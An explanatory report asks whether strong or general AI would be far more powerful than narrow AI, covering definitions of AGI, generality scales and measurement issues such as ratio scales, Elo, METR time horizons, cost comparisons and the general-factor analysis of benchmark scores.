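# Would strong AI be far more powerful than narrow AI?

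## What does the claim say, and what do "strong" and "narrow" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, is built for one task or a small family of tasks. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast collections of text, have a wider range. They can draft a letter, explain a tax form and repair a computer program. Strong AI, also called general AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can learn or perform nearly all the intellectual tasks people can.

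Many forecasts assume that strong AI would be tens or thousands of times more powerful than narrow AI. This assumption supports predictions of very fast economic growth and is part of the case for spending trillions of dollars on data centres and chips. But "powerful" can refer to skill at a task, the number of tasks a system can do, or wealth and influence in the world, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

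### Two senses of "strong AI"

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally has understanding and other mental states (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2023). Searle rejected the thesis, arguing that a person could answer questions in Chinese correctly by following written rules, without understanding the language.

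Later writers used the same two words to describe ability, and this report uses "strong AI" in that later sense from here on. A program could be strong in only one of the two senses. It might run a laboratory better than any scientist without having a mind, or have some inner life and be useless at everything. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set Searle's sense aside because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

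The term AGI has a separate history. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term became popular among computer scientists who disliked how their field had narrowed around projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. AGI was therefore contrasted with narrow AI from early on.

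Definitions of AGI vary, and some assume from the start that it would be far more powerful than narrow AI. Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter wrote of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording makes a large economic effect part of the definition, so saying that AGI would have one adds little. Some people also use "AGI" for a machine far beyond human ability, which again builds great power into the definition. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes this usage as recent. Strong AI as defined above requires breadth, but it doesn't require a large economic effect or ability far beyond a human's. Critics doubt that any definition is adequate. Yann LeCun and co-authors have attacked the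 existing ones, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) treats the concept itself as contested.

### Narrow systems, and why breadth differs from performance

The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible continuations from a given position and returns a move. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Each does its one job better than any human but can't do anything else.

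Morris and colleagues classify systems by both performance and generality because a system can be superb at what it does yet confined to a narrow range of tasks. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. Their examples date from 2023.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
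|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

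A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 "competent" at short essays and simple code but "emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so "emerging" overall. Musser gives the older example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and contrasts them with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

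Dividing AI into strong and narrow is a coarse way to record breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasters need to know the degree before they can say much about a system's likely impact. Their scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, all human cognitive tasks. A system at G.1 has mastered one task but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. A system at G.2 has mastered a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. G.3 covers several domains that require different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work, and G.4 covers most human cognitive domains. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving is a set of related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's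 2024 model, are both rated G.3, although Claude was much more capable. Strong AI would fall between G.4 and G.5.

The scale ranks the levels but doesn't measure the gaps between them, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the step from G.3 to G.4 is larger than the step from G.1 to G.2, let alone ten times larger.

### Four claims under one heading

People who say that strong AI would be far more powerful than narrow AI may have any of these in mind:

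- The quality claim: on any given task, a general system does better than a system built for that task.
- The coverage claim: for the same cost, a general system does far more tasks.
- The self-improvement claim: a general system improves itself, or designs its successors, until it is far ahead of anything narrow. This descends from the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.
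- The output claim: a general system yields far more economic output, or far more power for whoever controls it.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. If a general model loses to the specialist on every task for which a specialist exists, the quality claim is false, but the coverage claim may still be true because nobody has built a specialist for most tasks. The self-improvement claim concerns AI that improves AI, which requires being good at AI research. That is a fairly confined family of tasks, so a narrow system might in principle improve itself rapidly while a broad but mediocre one did not. The output claim depends on the economy as well as on the machine.

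### More powerful than what?

Each claim also depends on what strong AI is compared with, and there are at least three possibilities. The first is a single narrow system. The second is a collection of the best narrow systems for each task, used together. The third is that collection plus the people who use it, who choose the tool for each job, carry results from one tool to another and do whatever no tool can.

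The choice of what to compare a general system with can decide the answer. Suppose a company's work consists of 100 different tasks, and a general system does 90 of them acceptably (the numbers are invented). The general system covers 90 times as many tasks as one specialist that does a single task. If the company instead owns 80 specialists, each for a different task, the ratio falls to 90 to 80, or about 1.1. If employees use those 80 specialists and do the other 20 tasks themselves, all 100 tasks get done and the ratio falls to 0.9, even though the general system hasn't changed. Its defenders then have to argue from the cost and speed of replacing the employees.

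For the quality claim, strong AI should be compared with a single specialist system, since the question is which does that one task better. For the coverage claim, it should be compared with the whole collection of specialist systems, including the cost of building and maintaining each one. For the output claim, it should be compared with people using that collection, because offices and laboratories already work that way. For the self-improvement claim, it should similarly be compared with human AI researchers using good narrow tools.

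The boundary between a single system and a collection of systems is also less clear than it seems. Today's language models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly, so a general model could answer a chess question by running the chess engine Stockfish. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the components. They acknowledge as a drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

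Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much this can matter. The ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. For example, an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof.

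If a general model that calls Stockfish counts as one general system, it can play chess as well as Stockfish, and the quality claim becomes easy to satisfy at chess for a reason unrelated to general ability. A fair comparison has to give the collection of narrow systems something comparable, at least a simple program that sends each task to the right specialist.

### How large a gap have advocates named?

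In *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable* (2012), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had in mind machines at 100 to 1,000 times human level. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but he gave no number.

Both comparisons are with humans, so neither directly compares general with narrow AI. Converting them would require knowing how far narrow AI is from human level, and that distance varies by task. If strong AI scored 1,000 times the human level on an agreed measure of chess ability and Stockfish scored 900 times, strong AI would lead Stockfish by only about 11%. At drafting a contract, Stockfish would score zero, so there would be no ratio to compute. A thousandfold lead over people is therefore compatible with almost any lead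 over narrow systems, including none at a particular task.

"Human level" is a loose unit. Chalmers measured from the most intelligent human. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could be far above that sample and well below the most intelligent human. The ranking by Morris and colleagues also can't show how far a system exceeds the best human, because its top level means only that the system outperforms everyone. That level would include both a machine that narrowly beats the best human and one that is a thousand times better, if that phrase has a meaning.

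### Are today's models already general?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that human-level AI has arrived. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the university, they say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like architecture or superiority to humans, since no individual person would meet all those requirements. They consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is conversation good enough for a Turing test, and other researchers at the university found in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, meaning gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level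 problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and his co-authors hold that leading models have met the two lower tiers, and that we require no more than this of people. They answer the objection that models state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories too.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answer that this lowers the original standard, which was reliable competence in new situations. They argue that scores on fixed tests do not establish such competence, because developers train towards the tests and because similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons, for example, can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, but nobody credits pigeons with general intelligence. The warning about tests still has force, but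 the paper's treatment of mathematics is out of date. In February 2026 they could describe AI proofs as fast recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but Navier–Stokes is not an obscure problem.

Part of the disagreement goes back to Searle. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the *Nature* argument relies on functionalism, a theory of mind on which what counts is the right behaviour. That may be a good objection to saying that a model thinks, but it has little bearing on how much a model can do.

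Company leaders used the term AGI even more loosely in September 2026. After OpenAI unveiled Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society noted that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster.

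Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy and a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer precise enough to settle such disputes. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI was far off, the differences between definitions hardly mattered. If AI had improved evenly, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but progress was uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Astra's scores are also uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others.

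Chen and his co-authors set a lower standard than strong AI has to meet in the comparison with narrow AI. They ask whether a model matches an individual person, and no individual can do nearly all the intellectual tasks that people can. Their conclusion could therefore be right even if the models fall short of strong AI. Current models are still broad enough, at least G.3, for researchers to compare them directly with specialists, which nobody could do when Loosemore, Goertzel and Chalmers were writing.

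## What would it take to measure that one AI is ten times as capable as another?

Comparing a general model with a specialist on the same task can show which does better. To conclude that one is ten times as capable, a researcher also needs a scale on which "ten times" is meaningful. Most scores for AI systems either aren't on such a scale or measure something other than capability.

### Why "ten times" needs a ratio scale

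The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard types of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race show who was faster, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36 instead of 2. A ratio scale has a true zero, where none of the quantity is left. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 1.04 times as hot.

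The types differ in which changes to the numbers preserve their information. On an ordinal scale, a researcher can make any change that keeps the order. On an interval scale, she can multiply every number by a positive constant and then add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, she can only multiply, as in converting metres to feet. Adding a constant changes ratios, so "ten times as capable" only makes sense on a ratio scale.

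*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability has no good interval scale, let alone a ratio scale. A test score has to reflect the skill that the test covers, and that skill has to match the ability people care about. Both relationships can be approximate and still be good enough for a ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Similarly, sprint times are on a ratio scale and fast runners tend to be better footballers, but footballing ability isn't proportional to running speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has similar doubts about claims of thousandfold intelligence.

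For language models, both links are often weak. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of problems. He also cites studies in which small changes to the questions, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically.

### One test, several ratios

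Suppose system A answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly and system B answers 99%. The table gives four ways to compare them.

| Measure | System A | System B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times |
| Errors per 100 questions | 10 | 1 | One tenth |
| Odds of success | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 times |
| Chance of 50 correct answers in a row | 0.5% | 60.5% | About 117 times |

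Each row is on a ratio scale and each ratio is correct, though the last row assumes that errors strike at random and that nobody fixes them along the way. The rows count different things, and the job determines which one matters. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent may matter, with scientific breakthroughs, where almost any success rate would be transformative. Someone who checks every answer gets slightly more out of B than out of A, but someone who needs 50 correct steps without supervision gets almost nothing out of A. A small lead in accuracy can therefore become a roughly hundredfold lead in long jobs, which is probably the best argument for describing capability in such large multiples.

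The comparison also depends on which questions are on the test. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the examiner adds another 100 that neither system can answer. The systems have not changed, and B's accuracy is still 1.1 times A's (49.5% to 45%). But B made a tenth as many errors as A before, and now it makes 92% as many (101 to 110). B's odds of answering correctly fall from 11 times A's to 1.2 times.

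### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess, and similar ratings for language models use people's choices between two models' answers. If player A has a lead of L points over player B, then, ignoring draws:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−L/400))

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. The gap between 90% and 99% in the example above is about 417 points.

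The same rating lead gives the same odds of winning at every level, so Elo is an interval scale for those odds. It has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any predictions, but the ratio between ratings of 2,800 and 1,400 would fall from 2 to 1.58. Elo ratings can be converted to a ratio scale, the Bradley–Terry scale from which Elo derives. On that scale, a player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone.

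Even so, having ten times the odds of winning doesn't mean having ten times the ability. A player who wins 60% of single games, at odds of 1.5 to 1, will win 71% of best-of-seven matches, at odds of about 2.4 to 1, without having become any better. Lewis imagines two workers, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her "job Elo" will be far above Bob's. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% will rate them about the same. The best chess engines never lose to people, which makes their odds of winning practically infinite. Lewis thinks this is mainly because they don't make clear mistakes, and he doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for everything.

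### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define machine intelligence from first principles in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure is an agent's average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess, and E is the set of all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale where the most it can earn is 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight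 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can compute this number exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given environment. Ruling out every shorter program requires knowing which of them eventually finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in all cases. Legg and Joel Veness approximated the number in 2011 by testing simple agents on a random sample of short programs.

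The measure has a true zero, the score of an agent that earns no reward anywhere, so ratios are well defined once someone has chosen the reference computer. Choosing a different computer changes the weights and therefore the ratio between two agents. No agent can score more than 1, so once an agent scores above 0.1, no other agent can be ten times as intelligent by this definition.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

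François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system's credit for each task is how far the task differs from what the system has met before, divided by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. The final measure averages this credit over a range of tasks.

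Learning efficiency is a promising quantity to compare by ratio. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new task, one after 10 examples and the other after 1,000, it makes sense to say that the first needed a hundredth of the experience. But Chollet's full formula again relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. There is also no practical way to measure the prior knowledge of a model trained on much of the internet.

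The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's paper, are a practical substitute. In the original puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Models have caught up with the tests quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, and 87.5% with much more computing power. A harder version followed in 2025. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, also considers how many actions systems need compared with people, which brings it closer to measuring efficiency.

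The published scores are percentages and have the same problems as any other test score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. It is 1.6 times as good with the second harness if we compare the scores themselves, and 373 times as good if we compare how far each score is from 100%. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher.

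### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and co-authors based their measure on human psychology. They divide the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each area counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The ratio between the two scores is 2.1, but it depends on the equal weights, which are a convention. Suppose one system has full marks in three of the ten areas, another has full marks in those three and three more, and both score zero elsewhere. With equal weights, the scores are 30% and 60%, a ratio of 2. If the three shared areas were worth 20% each and the other seven split the rest equally, the scores would be 60% and 77%, a ratio of 1.3. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so no system could score more than 1.75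 times as much as GPT-5, however powerful it was. The AGI score can show which human abilities a model still lacks, but it can't support claims about systems far beyond people.

### Epoch's capability scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. An early version joined 38 benchmarks covering 179 models, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. The method relies on the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch fits this equation to the results:

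score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Fitting C, D and α to all the benchmark scores together lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test.

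Ratios between scores on Epoch's scale mean nothing, because its zero and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original version and 150 after Epoch changed the scale. It is less clear whether equal differences in score mean anything. Lewis argues that which differences count as equal depends on the choice of curve, and that the data can't settle which curve is right. In Epoch's own comparison, a straight line with cut-off ends fitted about as well as the S-curve. Lewis also notes that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This might explain part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress that year, though he considers the evidence far from conclusive.

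A high place on the index doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts on a task is used as its length. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve of its chance of success against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take, and models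 usually finish much sooner.

The horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

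Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is ten times as long as another's. It's much less clear that this makes the model ten times as capable. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks, so a tenfold increase, which is a little over three doublings, corresponds to about 20 points. He attributes this to the time people need rising exponentially as tasks become harder for them, which makes steady gains in ability look like exponential gains in time. He also points out that treating the horizon as capability has the odd consequence that the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

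Lewis finds a weak link between the length of the tasks a model can do and how useful it is, but takes seriously the argument that doubling the length doubles the usefulness because employers pay for labour by the hour. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR went from finding that AI slowed programmers down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%.

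Equal multiples aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

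The human times are also uncertain. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that shifts all the horizons together leaves the ratios between models roughly the same, so METR's comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves.

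The time horizon has a more basic limitation as a way to compare general with narrow AI. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons on other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Stockfish can't do any of METR's tasks, so it would have no horizon.

### The price of a given performance

Money is also on a ratio scale, so we can compare what models cost without a theory of intelligence. If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each solved task costs 20 cents on average, plus the cost of checking which answers are right. A model that solves the same tasks for 2 cents each is ten times as cheap.

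Such ratios change quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated in a September 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. They used five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, the price falls to about 8% of its original level in a year, and a tenfold price advantage is equivalent to about 11 months of progress. A comparison between a new general model and a two-year-old specialist might therefore mostly reflect the difference in their ages.

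A fall in price isn't a rise in capability, because the estimate holds performance fixed. The cheaper model does the same thing for less.

Researchers can also measure how much working time a better model saves. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a real ratio between two general models, but it comes from one task and also depends on the skill of the people using them.

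### A best score and a dependable score

All of these measures depend on what counts as success. A model that can do a task may still fail at it on some days, or when someone rewords the request. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped into families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

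The five leading models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Weaker models' scores dropped far more. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that came last.

| Standard of success | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 | 98.8% | 100% | 1.01 |
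| A correct answer on a single try | 68.7% | 97.8% | 1.4 |
| All 16 answers correct | 18.6% | 92.4% | 5.0 |

The two models are practically equal if we compare their best attempts, but Astra is five times as good for a business that needs the right answer every time.

You can't work out the dependable score from the single-try score alone. If Astra's errors were random, an accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. A user can catch random errors by asking several times, but not repeated ones.

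The results probably understate how dependable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The results also don't show that people are more dependable than models. On one question from each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores, and the researchers didn't have anyone answer the same question repeatedly.

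### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of general against narrow AI should give both the same tasks. Someone independent of both sides should draw these at random from a broad list, such as the tasks that people do for pay, because otherwise each side will choose tasks that suit it. The questions should also be new to every system. Kelly and colleagues, for example, keep 432 of their 544 questions private.

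Nobody can build a specialist for a kind of task that nobody has described yet, so testing only on entirely new kinds of task would guarantee that the general system won. A fairer test would give both sides a description of each new kind of task, a set of examples, and the same time and money to prepare. The general side could use these to adapt its model, and the narrow side could use them to build a new specialist.

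The strong AI should be compared with a collection of narrow systems that has its own program for assigning tasks, and both sides need the same total budget for training and running their systems. The running budget alone can change the result a great deal. When Kelly and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 spend more effort on reasoning, its dependable score nearly doubled, from 35.3% to 67.6%. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that many evaluations of AI agents have ignored differences in running costs, a gap that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard was designed to fill.

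Training costs make the answer depend on how many kinds of task the test includes. As an invented example, suppose that a general model costs $100 million to train and 10 cents per task to run, while each specialist costs $1 million to train and 1 cent per task to run. For 100 million tasks of 20 different kinds, the general model costs $110 million, about five times as much as the specialists, which cost $21 million. If the same number of tasks fell into 2,000 kinds, the specialists would cost about $2 billion, about 18 times as much as the general model. Whether the coverage claim is true might depend on where the real economy falls between 20 and 2,000 kinds of task.

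The result should be on a ratio scale, and the best candidate is probably the total cost of the tasks completed to an agreed standard of dependability. The researchers would have to report separately how many tasks each side couldn't do at all. They should also compare total costs instead of averaging the ratios for individual tasks, because the average can favour whichever side it is calculated from. If the general model costs a tenth as much as the specialists on one task and ten times as much on another, the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5, which seems to favour the general model. The same calculation from the specialists' side also gives about 5, in their favour.

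Researchers have already done several parts of this, including tests with private questions, tests that record running costs, and comparisons of price or working time on a ratio scale. No published test appears to have given a leading general model and a broad collection of specialists the same total budget and then compared them on unseen tasks. Matching the training budgets would be the hardest part, because companies rarely publish what a model cost to train. Nobody seems to have built a collection of specialists broad enough to compete across most office work, either. Testing one modest general model against a few dozen small specialists would be much cheaper, but the result might not hold for the largest models.

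## Is there a single general ability in AI systems?

Epoch's capability scale gives each model one number, on the assumption that a single ability underlies its scores on many tests. If there is no such ability, "general intelligence" may not be a quantity that one AI can have several times as much of as another. Canada has about three times as much land as India but about 3% as many people, so how many times as big it is depends on which kind of size is meant. How many times as intelligent one AI is as another might similarly depend on which kind of ability is meant.

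Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have a single general ability. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, was the reason. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores move perfectly in step.

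"General intelligence" in this sense describes how scores correlate within a group, not how many tasks any member can do, which is what people usually mean by the "general" in AGI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, observes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored the psychologists' meaning. Researchers have found a general factor in dogs and deer, so finding one in a group doesn't show that its members can do nearly everything people can.

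### How to look for a general factor

The simplest method is principal component analysis:

1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5.
3. Combine the tests into one score, using the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win.) This combined score is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue.
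4. Divide the eigenvalue by the total variance.

Krakauer did this analysis for 19 models on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component's eigenvalue was 4.50, so one combined score accounted for 90% of the variance. The next component's eigenvalue was only 0.35. If the tests were unrelated, the first eigenvalue would be 1 and the share 20%, rising to 5 and 100% if the tests ranked and spaced the models identically.

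The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair among p tests has the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1) × r. With a correlation of 0.5, which is about the human level, the share is 62.5% for four tests, 60% for five and 54% for twelve.

Factor analysis is a related method that allows for quirks in individual tests. It treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score on a test = loading × general factor + remainder

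The loading is how strongly the test reflects the factor. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to that test, such as confusing instructions or an unusual answer format. Kearns explains that principal component analysis has no separate term for this remainder, so it mixes those quirks into the supposed ability. Factor analysts often report a factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common, which isn't directly comparable to its share of all the variance.

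Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all those from the random tables.

### One factor dominates in every large study

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models on a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, law, health and history. The correlations between test scores were all positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but found the general factor and one weaker factor that combined reading and knowledge.

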